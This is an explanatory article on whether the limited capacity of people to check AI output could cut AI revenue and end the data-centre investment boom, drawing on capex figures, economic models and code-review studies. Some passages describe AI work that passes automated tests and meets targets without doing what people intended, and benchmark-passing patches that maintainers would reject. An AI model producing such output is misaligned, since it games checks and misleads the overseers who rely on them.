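# Could limits on human oversight of AI output bring down the AI investment boom?

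## The AI investment boom and the people who check AI output

The AI investment boom is the surge of spending on data centres, chips and power supply that began in 2023, soon after OpenAI's chatbot ChatGPT popularised generative AI. A handful of American technology companies account for most of the spending. They expect businesses and consumers to pay for far more AI than they use today. People who doubt this usually point to costs, competition or a shortage of electricity. Human attention is another possible limit. Much of what AI systems produce, such as contracts, software and medical notes, still needs a qualified person to check it before anyone relies on it, and each person can check only so much in a day. If AI output keeps growing and the number of people able to check it does not, checking could hold back the use of AI and the income needed to pay for the data centres.

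### Who pays whom

Businesses and individuals pay AI developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic to use their models. According to *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (Carpinelli, Natoli and Taboga, 2026), customers either buy a subscription for each user or, when their own software sends queries to a model, pay a metered fee per million tokens (a token is roughly one English word). If a shortage of reviewers led customers to send fewer queries, metered income would drop immediately, while subscription income would hold up until customers cancelled.

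The developers in turn pay cloud companies, which own the data centres and rent out computing power, either by the hour for each chip or under contracts with a minimum annual spend. Amazon, Microsoft and Google hold 65% of the world cloud market. The industry calls such very large builders of data centres hyperscalers, and usually includes Meta, although Meta builds mainly for its own apps. Hyperscalers pay chip designers, above all Nvidia, as well as server makers, construction firms and power suppliers.

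These roles overlap. Google trains its own models in its own data centres. Microsoft put more than $13 billion into OpenAI between 2019 and 2023, and Amazon and Google have invested in Anthropic. Carpinelli and colleagues report that Anthropic runs its models largely on Amazon's cloud. So some of the revenue that cloud companies book probably started out as investors' money rather than customers'. The hyperscalers' bet depends partly on whether OpenAI and Anthropic can keep raising money to honour multi-year computing contracts, according to *科技巨头AI投资狂潮 总投入突破1万亿美元* (2026), a report on the Chinese financial news site 金融界.

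Investors and lenders cover whatever gap remains. The hyperscalers at first paid with cash they already had, but by June 2026 they were increasingly raising money on the financial markets (Associated Press, *AI stock slump raises the question if investors are just taking profits*, 2026). In the third quarter of 2026, for example, capital spending at Alphabet, Google's parent, was 121% of its operating cash flow, and the company sold $12.4 billion of stock and $28.7 billion of notes (Rijo, *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit*, 2026).

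### The size of the boom

Capital spending is money a company puts into long-lived assets, here mainly data centres, chips and power supply. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) tracks how much the four largest spenders tell investors they expect to spend for the year. These forecasts rose between January and October.

| Company | Plan for 2026, as of January | Plan for 2026, as of October |
|---|---|---|
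| Amazon | $200 billion | $220 billion |
| Alphabet (Google) | $175–185 billion | $195–205 billion |
| Microsoft | over $140 billion (estimate) | $170 billion |
| Meta | $115–135 billion | $135–145 billion |

The total for the four companies in the table is $720–740 billion. *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) gives a figure of $828 billion, which takes the top of each range and adds up to $88 billion from SpaceX, the owner of the AI developer xAI. The analyst firm TrendForce counts nine American and Chinese companies and expects a total of $957 billion, about twice the 2025 figure, according to Telecompaper's *Hyperscaler capex to exceed USD1.5 tln in 2027*. Between July and September, the four companies spent over $210 billion, 84% more than a year earlier.

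None of these totals measures AI spending exactly. Amazon's cloud arm accounted for $51.1 billion of the $78.7 billion the company spent in the third quarter, but that arm also serves customers who don't use AI. The totals may also leave out some AI construction. Meta, for example, owns only 20% of two data-centre projects in Louisiana and Texas, which have an expected cost of $41 billion, and will pay rent on them later.

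The strain shows in free cash flow, the cash that a company's operations bring in less its capital spending. The four companies' combined free cash flow was $62 billion over the twelve months to September, which Fitzgerald calculates is 70% less than a year before. Goldman Sachs strategists expect the five largest American hyperscalers to spend $1.2 trillion in 2027 and estimate that they will need about $300 billion a year in AI revenue to break even, according to *إنفاق عمالقة الذكاء الاصطناعي مرشح لتجاوز 1.2 تريليون دولار في 2027* (2026), a report in the Saudi business daily الاقتصادية. Outsiders cannot easily tell how close the companies are to that figure, because they do not publish a formal split between AI revenue and ordinary cloud revenue.

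### Bubbles, corrections and failed technologies

A bubble is a period when prices and investment rise beyond what the assets' later income can support. A correction is a fall in AI asset prices, AI capital spending, or both. One can fall without the other, so it helps to specify which has fallen in each case.

A company's share price can fall while its spending continues and demand for its products grows, as happened after Alphabet's October results. Google Cloud's revenue doubled to $31 billion in the third quarter (Gerut, 2026, *Alphabet's Google Cloud revenue doubles to $31 billion*), but Alphabet's shares fell by almost 13% in a day. Chittum (2026), in *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card*, links the fall to missed forecasts and slower growth in the search business. Alphabet left its spending plan for 2026 unchanged and said it would spend significantly more in 2027. Spending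 can also fall when nobody has lost confidence. Microsoft lowered its plan by $5 billion in October because outside suppliers were late in delivering capacity.

An investment boom can collapse without the technology failing. Internet companies' shares collapsed after 2000, and the internet went on to reshape the economy. A shortage of reviewers can arise even if AI is good at its work, because a system that produces more usable drafts gives reviewers more to read.

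### How one study tests for a bubble

Calling something a bubble requires an estimate of what the asset ought to be worth. Wang and Chen (2026), in *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?*, begin with the standard split of a price into two parts:

P = F + B

Here F is the fundamental value (the income investors can expect from the asset, discounted for time and risk) and B is the bubble component. Investors can rationally hold an overpriced asset as long as they expect to sell it for more. If they require a return of 10% a year, then in the simplest version of the model B has to grow 10% a year for as long as the bubble lasts.

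Analysts can't observe F directly, so they estimate it. Wang and Chen define "residual exuberance" as the natural logarithm of the price minus that of the estimated value. A share priced at $150 with an estimated value of $100 scores about 0.41. A high score may only mean that the analyst has missed some source of future growth, so Wang and Chen want several kinds of evidence before applying the label.

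Their framework has five parts. First, an analyst sorts companies by how much of their business depends on AI, rather than by how often they mention it. Second, the analyst estimates fundamental values under several scenarios, from slow adoption to overbuilding. Third, the analyst runs statistical tests for explosive prices, in which each rise feeds the next, or for faster-than-exponential growth with oscillations that speed up. These tests can date a run-up in prices, but they cannot distinguish a bubble from a business whose income is growing explosively. Fourth, the analyst measures hype, using news volume, fund flows and share issues, and checks whether it is rising faster than earnings.

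The last part asks whether the data centres can pay for themselves, and it is the one that bears most directly on checking. Wang and Chen give a simplified condition:

AI revenue ≥ (capital spending ÷ L) + operating costs + (r × K)

L is the useful life of the equipment in years, K the capital invested so far, and r the cost of that capital. Alphabet, for example, spends about 65% of its technical investment on servers and networking equipment with an expected life of six years. One quarter's purchases of this equipment, roughly $33 billion, add about $5.5 billion a year in depreciation. If the equipment lasted only three years, they would add $11 billion a year. The condition is lenient in one respect, since it spreads only the current year's purchases, while a company that has been building since 2023 is also writing off those of earlier years. A shortage of reviewers would lower the left-hand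 side by keeping revenue down.

From these results, an analyst would place each segment of the industry in one of four classes: buildout (heavy investment backed by plausible income), boom, bubble risk, or fragile bubble (explosive prices and a business that depends on new financing). Wang and Chen conclude that AI is a "real technological revolution with localized bubble dynamics". They see the most danger in the valuations of private AI developers, in application companies with thin profits and in speculative data-centre projects. They see the least in the big suppliers of chips and computing, which already have large revenues.

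This is mostly a reasoned judgement, because Wang and Chen specify the data and regressions for a test but do not run it. Their evidence stops in May 2026. Since then, the companies' cloud businesses have grown faster and their cash position has worsened. Four of the five companies in Quiroz-Gutierrez's count, all but Microsoft, had negative free cash flow in the third quarter.

### What checking AI output involves

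Suppose a company asks its lawyer for a supply agreement, and an AI system drafts forty pages in a couple of minutes. The lawyer compares the draft with what the two sides agreed. This is slower than proofreading, because the worst fault may be a missing clause, and nothing on the page shows that it is missing. The lawyer then checks whether the defined terms match throughout, whether the statute in clause 14 exists and is still in force, and what happens under this wording if the supplier delivers three months late. Finally, the lawyer approves the document and takes responsibility for it, so the client can complain to the lawyer, or sue, if the contract is defective.

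Software can take over some of this work more easily than the rest. A program can find a broken cross-reference instantly, but it cannot lose a licence to practise, and a client who wants somebody to answer for the contract will still want a person or firm behind it.

Checking capacity is the amount of AI output that qualified people can review properly in a given time. For example, if a proper review takes two hours, a lawyer might check four contracts a day and a team of five might check twenty. The team keeps up as long as the AI system drafts no more than twenty contracts a day. If the system drafts two hundred, the company faces a checking bottleneck, where output exceeds checking capacity and limits how many contracts the company can review properly. The company can let the drafts queue or hire more lawyers, who take years to train. It can also use machine checking, which tests the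 drafts with software, formal proof or another AI model. Or it can send out contracts that nobody has read, which is unchecked use. If it only lets the queue grow, it has little reason to pay for the extra drafts. Catalini, Hui and Wu have built a formal model of this gap between what AI can do and what people can afford to check.

Wang and Chen list human oversight among the things to examine in companies that sell AI agents, which are systems that carry out whole tasks by themselves. They expect concerns about reliability, auditing and liability to slow adoption in regulated industries, but they do not estimate by how much.

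### The hypothesis

The argument that limits on oversight could end the boom has three steps, and evidence can support or weaken each one.

1. **Checking capacity binds.** In the uses that developers rely on for their income, AI output outgrows the capacity to review it, and customers do not get round the problem through machine checking or unchecked use. Signs of this would be lengthening review queues, and a volume of accepted work that grows much more slowly than the volume of drafts.
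2. **Use or revenue falls short of plan.** The comparison has to be with the plan and not with last year. AI revenue could double and still disappoint companies that had built for it to triple.
3. **Investors and lenders react.** They sell shares, charge more for loans or refuse to lend, and the hyperscalers then cut their capital spending.

All three have to hold. If each had an even chance of holding if the earlier ones did, the chance of all three holding would be one in eight. These odds are only illustrative, but they show why a convincing story about overworked reviewers isn't enough to forecast a crash.

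Too little checking of AI output could hurt the AI industry financially in three ways. The first is stalled deployment, in which customers keep AI systems in trials or narrow uses because they cannot review what wider use would produce. The second is liability costs, which arise when uncaught errors lead to damages and higher insurance premiums, making AI more expensive to use or sell. The third is a precautionary pullback, in which developers, customers or governments delay, restrict or withdraw AI systems because they cannot confirm that the systems are safe. Avoiding one of these problems can worsen another. For example, a company that skips the check avoids the stall but takes on more liability.

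Central bankers already worry about risks close to the later links in this chain. Andrew Bailey, the governor of the Bank of England, said in November 2026 that AI investment would threaten financial stability if markets overvalued the returns, profits came late or public trust weakened, according to EconoTimes' *BoE's Bailey says AI investment poses risks to financial stability* (2026). Stalled deployment would delay profits, but so would many problems unrelated to checking AI output.

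The opposing view is that firms will automate checking where they can and skip it where they are willing to take the risk, so a shortage of reviewers will never hold back revenue for long. On this view, any correction will come from overbuilding, expensive credit or competition. The latest company results tend to support this. Chittum reported that Microsoft's finance chief, Amy Hood, told analysts in October that "we still have demand that exceeds supply", which is hard to reconcile with customers already having more AI output than they can review. But this evidence is weaker than it sounds, because demand for computing includes capacity that AI developers reserve years ahead. A developer can keep renting chips for some time after its customers run out of people to check the output.

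## How checking capacity can cap the value of AI output

Suppose a company has ten reviewers who each work six hours a day, and a proper check takes 30 minutes. Each reviewer can check twelve items a day, so the team can check 120. If the company's AI agents produce 600 items a day, it can either release the other 480 unchecked or hold them in a queue. After twenty working days, the queue would contain 9,600 items, which would take the team eighty working days to check.

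A company that reviews everything can accept at most 120 items a day, even if its agents produce 600. To review all 600, it would need fifty reviewers or a check that takes six minutes per item.

### The limit on speed

A similar limit applies to each task. Suppose an item used to take 150 minutes, of which 120 went on doing the work and 30 on checking it. Checking then took 20% of the time. Even if AI did the work instantly, the 30 minutes of checking would remain, so the whole task could go five times faster and no more. The general formula is:

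speed-up = 1 ÷ (c + (1 − c) ÷ g)

Here c is the share of the original time spent on checking, and g is how many times faster AI does the rest. If c is 0.2, an AI system that works ten times faster than a person speeds up the whole task 3.6 times, and one that works a hundred times faster speeds it up 4.8 times. Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law, after Gene Amdahl, who made the argument in 1967 about computers with many processors. Most of the benefit comes from the first tenfold improvement, which makes the next one harder to sell.

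The size of the checking bottleneck depends a great deal on what happens to the people who used to do the drafting. Before AI, the team of ten reviewers worked with forty drafters, and together they produced 120 items a day in 300 hours of work. If AI takes over the drafting and all forty drafters become reviewers, all fifty people can check 600 items a day, and the company gets its full fivefold gain. If the drafters aren't qualified to check, or the company has already dismissed them, output stays at 120 items a day.

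### The model of Catalini, Hui and Wu

Christian Catalini of MIT, Xiang Hui of Washington University and Jane Wu of UCLA modelled the economics of this problem in *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (February 2026). AGI (artificial general intelligence) here means AI that can work with broad autonomy across many tasks. In issue 447 of the AI research newsletter *Import AI*, Clark (2026) summarised the paper's forecast as machines taking over most labour and people moving into checking.

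The model starts with the cost of automation. The authors line up all the tasks in the economy from the easiest to automate (i = 0) to the hardest (i = 1). The cost of having AI do task i is:

c_A(i) = i ÷ K_C

K_C combines computing power with the knowledge that AI systems can draw on. When K_C doubles, every task costs half as much to automate. A company gives a task to AI when c_A, the cost of automating it, is lower than w, the wage it would otherwise pay a person.

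The cost of checking the result is:

c_H(i) = w × t(i) ÷ S

The expert's wage is again w. The feedback delay, t(i), is the time that passes before anyone finds out whether the work was right. S is the checker's stock of experience. The delay matters because the authors count more than the minutes an expert spends reading. Whoever approves a piece of work stays answerable for it until the truth comes out, and the formula puts a price on that whole period. Experience lowers the cost because an expert can foresee many problems without waiting for them to happen. A company pays for the check if c_H is below its checking budget, B. (This B has nothing to do with the bubble component in Wang and Chen's formula.)

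Suppose the wage is $100 an hour, experience is 10 and the budget is $1,000. These numbers are illustrative, because the paper contains no estimates of them. A repair to a computer program shows whether it works within an hour, so checking it costs $100 × 1 ÷ 10, or $10. The late-delivery clause in a supply agreement may not face a real test until a dispute three years later, after about 6,000 working hours, so checking it costs $60,000. AI can draft both cheaply, but on these figures the company can afford to check only the repair.

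The two costs sort tasks into four zones:

| | Affordable to check | Too expensive to check |
|---|---|---|
| Cheap to automate | Safe industrial zone (the program repair) | Runaway risk zone (the supply agreement) |
| Expensive to automate | Artisan zone (mending a leaking pipe) | Pure tacit zone (choosing which start-up to back) |

More computing power moves tasks from the bottom row to the top, and a loss of human experience moves them from the left column to the right.

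In practice, companies usually pay a lawyer closer to a few hours' fees than $60,000 to check a contract. A good lawyer's S may be far above 10, or the fee may cover only a small part of the risk. It is hard to tell because nobody has a unit for measuring S. The formula is useful for ranking tasks, but it cannot show where the border between the columns is.

The next step is to count tasks. Out of every 100, suppose that AI can do 80 affordably, that people can afford to check 50, and that 40 belong to both groups. In the authors' notation:

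- m_A, the share AI can do affordably, is 0.8.
- m_H, the share people can afford to check, is 0.5.
- Δm, the measurability gap, is m_A − m_H, or 0.3.
- s_v, the verifiable share, is 0.4.

The measurability gap understates the problem here. AI can do 40 tasks that nobody can afford to check, but the gap is only 30 because it subtracts the ten tasks that people can check and AI cannot do. The paper acknowledges this and treats the larger figure, 40, as the source of danger. It later measures s_v against the tasks AI actually does, which gives 40 out of 80, or 0.5. The examples below use that value.

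### What counts as productive

Only checked AI labour adds to productive capacity in the model:

L_m = T_m + s_v × L_a

L_m is the economy's capacity for measurable work, T_m is the human time spent on that work, and L_a is the amount of AI labour in use. If T_m is 20, L_a is 400 and s_v is 0.5, capacity is 220. Doubling AI labour to 800 raises capacity to 420 if s_v stays at 0.5. If s_v falls to 0.25 at the same time, the extra AI labour adds nothing and capacity stays at 220.

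Some of the unchecked remainder does harm:

X_A = (1 − τ) × (1 − s_v) × L_a

Alignment, τ, is how closely AI systems do what people intend, on a scale from 0 to 1. With L_a at 800, s_v at 0.5 and τ at 0.9, X_A is 40. The paper calls X_A the "Trojan Horse" externality. It is work that passes the automated tests and hits the targets but fails to do what people wanted, and it uses up resources that people could otherwise consume or invest.

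This leaves 360 units of harmless AI labour that nobody checked. The equation for L_m counts them as zero, which seems too low. A sound contract protects the client whether or not a lawyer has read it. Without a lawyer's review, the client doesn't know the contract is sound, and that knowledge is worth something, but rarely as much as the whole contract.

In another respect the model is gentler than the team of ten. The authors combine measurable capacity with human steering and checking as follows:

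L_E = L_nm^(1 − α) × L_m^α

L_E is effective labour, L_nm is experience multiplied by the time people spend on steering and checking, and α is a number between 0 and 1. If α is 0.5, a hundredfold rise in L_m makes effective labour ten times larger with no extra reviewers. Returns therefore diminish, but effective labour has no ceiling, even though the paper describes checking as the weakest link. The basic formula for s_v also depends on which kinds of task are economical for people to check, not on how many items are waiting. The paper's text adds that experts will be unable to keep up with the volume and will have to check samples. This backlog makes a stronger case for a hard cap on AI output than the equations do.

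### Where the next experts come from

Catalini, Hui and Wu expect the shortage of checkers to get worse. People become experts by doing routine work under supervision, and AI is taking over routine work. The authors call this the "missing junior loop" and write it as:

change in S per year = T_m + T_sim − d × S

T_sim is time spent practising in simulations, and d is the share of experience lost each year. If T_m is 0.5, d is 0.1 and nobody uses simulations, experience settles at 5. If AI takes over half of the routine work, experience eventually falls to 2.5, and every check costs twice as much. Simulated practice could fill the gap, but someone would have to pay for it, because practice contracts don't earn a law firm money the way a trainee's first real contracts do.

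Murray, in *Seeing real value from AI depends on being able to verify its outputs*, reports one early sign, a fall of about 16% in employment among younger workers in jobs exposed to AI. That research, from 2025, measures jobs for beginners and cannot show how many experts there will be in 2035.

The process is also slow. With d at 10% a year, experience in the example falls by 9% in the first two years, and half of the decline takes seven years. Checking capacity might rise at first, because senior staff with nobody to train have more time to review. Shareholders and lenders, by contrast, reconsider their positions every quarter. The loss of junior posts could make a checking bottleneck last much longer, but it is unlikely to start a correction in the next year or two.

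The paper also describes a second process, the "codifier's curse". When an expert strikes out a clause or rejects a piece of code, the correction becomes training data, and AI learns to do more of that expert's work. Any one expert could refuse to take part, but a rival would accept the fee. This makes automation cheaper, so there is more AI output to check, and it gives people less reason to spend years becoming experts, though it doesn't reduce S in the equations. But records of past mistakes also make checking easier, and the paper recommends that companies collect them. The net effect could raise or lower checking capacity.

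Pay may be a more immediate problem. An expert with twice the experience halves the cost of a check at a given wage, but if that expert charges three times as much, the check costs 50% more.

### Why companies may not wait for the check

Catalini, Hui and Wu predict that limited checking capacity will push companies towards using AI output unchecked, rather than slow them down until their reviewers catch up. They write that the bottleneck "does not stop deployment".

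AI might save a company $50 on a task that would cost $80 to check. Without a check, the expected damage from errors is $60, but the company would pay only $10 of that, and its customers and other people would bear the rest. The company would lose $30 if it checked the work and gain $40 if it didn't, so it will skip the check, even though the expected damage exceeds the saving and leaves society as a whole $10 worse off.

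How much a company spends on checking AI output depends on how much of the damage it expects to pay for, which the paper calls the priced liability. Checking budgets collapse when this liability is close to zero. In industries where it is high, such as health care, finance and defence, the paper predicts that companies will pay for experts, begin with narrow uses such as drafting and triage, and resist full automation longest. Outside these industries, Murray writes, programmers try to review AI-written code line by line but can't keep up with the volume, and the code often goes out anyway.

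A checking bottleneck would deprive the AI industry of revenue only if customers held back from deploying AI, and the economists with the fullest model of the bottleneck expect many customers to deploy it anyway. If they are right, deployment would stall mostly in regulated industries, and AI companies could keep selling to everyone else.

The harm would appear once the feedback delay has passed. The paper compares the danger with two earlier failures of automated systems. In the flash crash of 2010, trading algorithms reacting to one another drained the American stock market of buyers within minutes. In 2021 the property company Zillow stopped buying homes after its pricing algorithm had systematically overvalued them. Both systems seemed to be working until they suddenly failed. A similar failure in widely used AI agents could hurt AI companies through lawsuits, more expensive insurance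 or a loss of trust, but neither of the earlier failures ended a wider investment boom.

### From the model to a correction

The paper does not model share prices, lenders or an investment cycle. It assumes that a fixed fraction of the economy's capital goes into computing, and its core model takes the growth of computing power as given. Hyperscalers in the model therefore cannot overbuild, or lose confidence and cancel data centres. Capital can shrink if harmful AI output uses up enough resources, but that is a loss of real wealth, not a fall in asset prices. The paper advises investors on what to buy and what to avoid, but bases this advice on its general argument rather than a model of financial markets.

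To get from the model to a correction, one would first have to add revenue. A simple version is:

R = p × L_a × (s_v + u × (1 − s_v))

R is AI revenue, p is the price of a unit of AI labour, and u is the share of uncheckable work that customers buy anyway. L_a is now the amount that developers can sell. Suppose they can sell 100 units at $1 each, half of the work is checkable (s_v = 0.5), and they need $75 to cover their costs. If customers refuse all uncheckable work, revenue is $50, which is $25 short of those costs. If customers accept 90% of it, revenue is $95. The developers break even when u is 0.5. Much of the disagreement about oversight and the AI boom is about the size of u, and the paper's argument implies that u will be high wherever liability is low.

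The model lacks three more pieces. Companies order data centres years ahead, so it would need to include their revenue forecasts as well as their actual revenue. It would also need to specify how investors and lenders respond when the forecasts prove too high, and how quickly hyperscalers then cut their capital spending, given the contracts they have already signed.

The paper also suggests a different cause of disappointing revenue. Catalini, Hui and Wu expect competition to push the price of measurable work down towards the cost of the computing it uses. Profits would then go to companies that can guarantee a result and pay compensation when it is wrong. In the formula above, p would fall, and R could fall with it even if there were plenty of reviewers. A correction that began this way might be mistaken for one caused by a checking bottleneck, because prices would be falling while the bottleneck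 was also present.

### Is checking bounded by biology?

According to *In tomorrow's AI economy, what's the role of humans?* (2026), MIT Sloan's press release about the paper, biology fixes the time a person needs to check AI output. Farsight, a futures magazine that interviewed Catalini, also describes the limit as biological. The formula for c_H doesn't support so strong a claim, because the wage is a market price, experience grows with training, and better tools can shorten the feedback delay. A reviewer's hours are limited, but the number of items they can check in an hour can change.

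The remedies proposed by Catalini and his co-authors rely on this. They recommend software that condenses an AI agent's behaviour into signals an expert can read quickly, simulated practice for beginners, and cryptographic records of how each output was produced. Catalini also founded MIT's Cryptoeconomics Lab. MIT Sloan adds that AI could help train experts faster than ever before.

Some delays in checking will not shrink, though. No software can make the dispute that tests a delivery clause happen sooner, or a side effect that takes five years to appear. An AI reviewer would face these delays too, because they have little to do with the human brain.

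The paper's claim that checking will stay scarce is partly true by definition. Once a check becomes measurable, the paper reclassifies it as execution, which AI can do, so only checks that are hard to automate still count as checking. Its example of a reclassified check is a unit test, a small program that tests whether a piece of code behaves as it should.

AI revenue depends on how much checking is left for people. Suppose that 20 of the 30 minutes in each review go on cross-references and citations, and ten on judgement. If software takes over the 20 minutes, the ten reviewers can check 360 items a day instead of 120. The daily backlog halves, from 480 to 240, and the limit on speed rises from five times to fifteen. The company then has far less reason to cut back on AI, even though the judgement is as hard to automate as before.

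A company could also use a second AI system as the reviewer. The paper's model allows for this, and the cost falls as computing power grows, so machine checking eventually becomes cheaper than any expert. But the paper argues that a checker built like the system it checks will tend to make the same mistakes. If an AI system gets 5% of items wrong, a checker that misses one error in ten leaves 0.5% of all items wrong. A checker with the same blind spots might miss six in ten and leave 3% wrong. The model represents this with a penalty factor, which the paper assumes to be much greater than 1 but does not estimate. If companies could keep the factor close to 1 by using different AI models for the two jobs, machine checking would remove much of the bottleneck.

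### Judgement as the scarce input

Other economists think the limit will be people's ability to decide what to ask AI for. Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2025), in *Machine Intelligence and Human Judgment*, ask readers to imagine an island of millions of geniuses who work nonstop for modest wages. The geniuses would be of little use to a company that didn't know what to ask them to do.

In *Prediction, Judgment, and Complexity*, Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2018) model AI as an improvement in prediction. Their model centers on "judgment", meaning the process of working out what each outcome is worth. A bank's AI system might estimate a 5% chance that a payment is fraudulent, but somebody still has to decide how bad it is to block an honest payment compared with letting a fraudulent one through.

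In *The Economics of Bicycles for the Mind*, Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2025) divide judgement into two abilities. Opportunity judgement means recognising where to start or improve a process, and payoff judgement means knowing which action to take in a given situation. In their model, tools such as AI replace skill in carrying out the work and always raise the value of opportunity judgement, but not necessarily that of payoff judgement.

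Catalini, Hui and Wu build on this work but disagree with it on two points. They expect AI to acquire much of this judgement as companies gather more data, so they don't think people can count on remaining the only ones who have it. They also argue that the volume of work to check matters more than whether people can understand it, because a manager who can judge one agent's work well may not have time to judge the work of a hundred.

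AI revenue could fall below plan either because companies lack the capacity to check AI output or because they lack ideas for using AI. Company accounts would look much the same in both cases, but reviewers' workloads would differ. With too little checking capacity, drafts would pile up faster than reviewers could read them, whereas with too few ideas, companies would order fewer drafts and reviewers would have time to spare.

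## What has been measured where AI output meets human review

Software is the easiest place to look for a backlog of unreviewed drafts, because programmers' tools record every change, who reviewed it and how long each step took. A programmer proposes a change by opening a pull request. A colleague reads it and either approves it or asks for corrections. Someone then merges the change into the product's code.

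### A company that doubled its pull requests

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a mid-sized business software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double merged pull requests per engineer within a year. The company did not cap developers' use of its AI tools.

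The average active developer opened 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026. AI caused at least part of this increase, and possibly all of it. A comparison of each developer's output before and after they started using AI found that AI multiplied output by about 1.5, after using colleagues whose AI use had not changed to remove trends that affected everyone. The rest of the increase reached all developers at once in early 2026, and the data cannot show whether better models, AI reviewers or something unrelated caused it.

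The company's pull requests grew to 3.1 times their early-2025 level, while the number of people reviewing them grew to only 1.5 times. On average, each reviewer had about twice as much to check, and human review became rarer and less thorough.

| Share of pull requests with | At the start | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A written comment from a human reviewer | about 39% | about 21% |
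| An automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

The median reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month, but approved roughly twice as many without comment. In some of those silent approvals, the reviewer may have read the code carefully and found nothing wrong. A programmer can also review and comment on far more than three pull requests a month. The company could have moved people from writing code to reviewing it, but its target counted only merged code.

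Review also slowed down. Pull requests labelled as AI-written took about 20% longer to get from the first human review to merging than other pull requests of similar size by the same author in the same month. Across the company, the slowest tenth of merged changes took at least 66 hours from first commit to merging at the worst point in 2025, and that figure then fell. For changes that received written human comments, the same figure rose from 63 hours before the surge to a peak of about 114, and was still about 73 in 2026. The company caught up by sending fewer changes through thorough review, not by reviewing them faster.

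The company's reviewers were overworked and checking was delayed, but this did not hold back its use of AI. Its spending on Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, rose from $42 per developer in July 2025 to $856 in April 2026. Over the same months, pull requests per developer rose about 1.7 times. The company might eventually question what it gets for spending twenty times as much.

The share of pull requests that undid an earlier change, known as reverts, did not rise. This is reassuring about faults that show up quickly, but it provides little evidence about security holes or code that nobody will understand in two years, because those problems take much longer to appear than the study lasted.

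He and colleagues studied a single company that was unusually keen on AI, and its developers chose when to start using it. The average gain from adopting AI ranged from about 14% to 42% depending on the statistical method, not counting the further gains that came with heavier use. In code from before 2022, the gain was about 12%, too small to distinguish from zero, so companies with mostly old software may have much less extra work to review.

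Other software projects show a milder version of the same pattern. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers 2,135 open-source code collections belonging to AI developers and other organisations with AI projects. By the end of the period, 17% of pull requests showed traces of AI. Another person formally reviewed about 80% of pull requests without such traces, and that rate barely changed after coding agents arrived. The rate for AI pull requests was typically about eight percentage points lower, but the gap disappeared when the analysis weighted the figures by contributor, so a few prolific people probably account for it. Among contributors the study calls "fleet operators", the review rate fell from about 50% in early 2024 to below 30%.

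AI reviewers relieve some of this pressure, but they also produce comments that someone has to check. In *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), a survey and interview study, 89% of developers said they check whether AI comments on the code they review are valid. The study found no sign that AI review removes the difficulty of handling more pull requests. The interviews suggest that teams turn to AI reviewers because the teams already have too much to read.

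### Much more code, slightly more software

*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) is a much larger study and covers later stages of software production. It uses data on more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, the main website for sharing code. It matches each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from the same week one year earlier, when fewer people were using AI. The tools fall into three generations: autocomplete, agents that work alongside a programmer, and agents that work alone. The table shows the combined effect of adopting all three.

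| Measure of output | Multiple of the level without AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits (saved batches of changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases (packaged versions for users) | 1.3 |

The authors attribute the decline from top to bottom to human bottlenecks. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI output and human effort, which means that more of one is a poor replacement for the other. With equal weights, chosen here for illustration, the formula for one stage of production is:

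Y = (0.5 × A^(−3) + 0.5 × H^(−3))^(−1/3)

Y is the stage's output, A is the material arriving from the previous stage, and H is the human effort at this stage. The elasticity of 0.25 gives the exponent, (0.25 − 1) ÷ 0.25 = −3. If A and H both start at 1 and H stays there, doubling A raises output by 21%, and even an unlimited supply of A raises it by only 26%. Catalini, Hui and Wu's formula for effective labour had no such ceiling, so on this point the software data support a tighter limit than their equations do.

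But human effort here includes everything people do at each stage, not just checking. A colleague's review comes after the pull request, so it could explain at most the drop from 2.5 to 1.3. Most of the drop from 17.3 happens before a colleague has anything to review. Some of that earlier drop may come from programmers reading AI code and throwing it away, and some from AI writing long-winded code.

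The number of releases is also an awkward measure because a team that publishes a new version every month can put three times as many changes into each one without publishing more often. At the company that He and colleagues studied, the share of pull requests that were merged fell only from 91% to 85%, so nearly all the extra code got past review. If other companies are similar, the missing releases have more to do with integration, testing and product decisions than with delays in review.

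Demirer and his co-authors then checked whether people used the extra software. They counted new applications in the Apple App Store, the Google Play Store, the Chrome Web Store and SourceForge. Since mid-2025 the number of new applications has grown quickly in Apple's and Chrome's stores, more slowly in Google's, and hardly at all on SourceForge. Total use of new applications in their first three months did not rise on any of the four platforms, and a growing share had almost no users.

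Demirer and colleagues suggest that the extra applications may be poor or that users may need time to find them, but their data cannot distinguish between these explanations. Careless checking could be one cause of poor quality. But these applications had already reached the app stores, so a shortage of reviewers did not delay them. More reviewers would not fix weak demand or slow distribution.

The study leaves out most software that companies write for their own use. This omission matters for AI revenue because those companies are among the AI developers' most important customers.

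### METR's trials

Neither of these studies assigned AI to developers at random. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, ran a randomised trial between February and June 2025. Sixteen experienced open-source developers picked 246 tasks from their own to-do lists, and METR randomly allowed or forbade AI on each task. The developers took 19% longer when they could use AI.

The extra time in this result included writing prompts, waiting and making corrections as well as checking, and the tools date from early 2025, though people still cite it as evidence that checking AI output uses up the time AI saves. METR began a new trial with more developers and newer tools in August 2025. In February, METR (2026) called the new data an unreliable signal, mainly because a growing number of developers refused to take part if they might have to work without AI. Those developers probably gained the most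 from AI, so the trial would tend to understate its benefit. Their refusal also suggests that checking AI's work had not put them off using it.

METR next tested quality rather than speed. Developers of AI systems often measure progress with benchmarks that run automated tests on AI-written code. In March, METR (2026) reported that the people who maintain the software would not merge many of the patches that pass such tests. Since reviewers also turn down some good work, METR measured the acceptance rate for AI patches as a share of the rate for human-written reference patches, which was 68%. An acceptance rate of 34% for AI patches, for example, would count as 50%.

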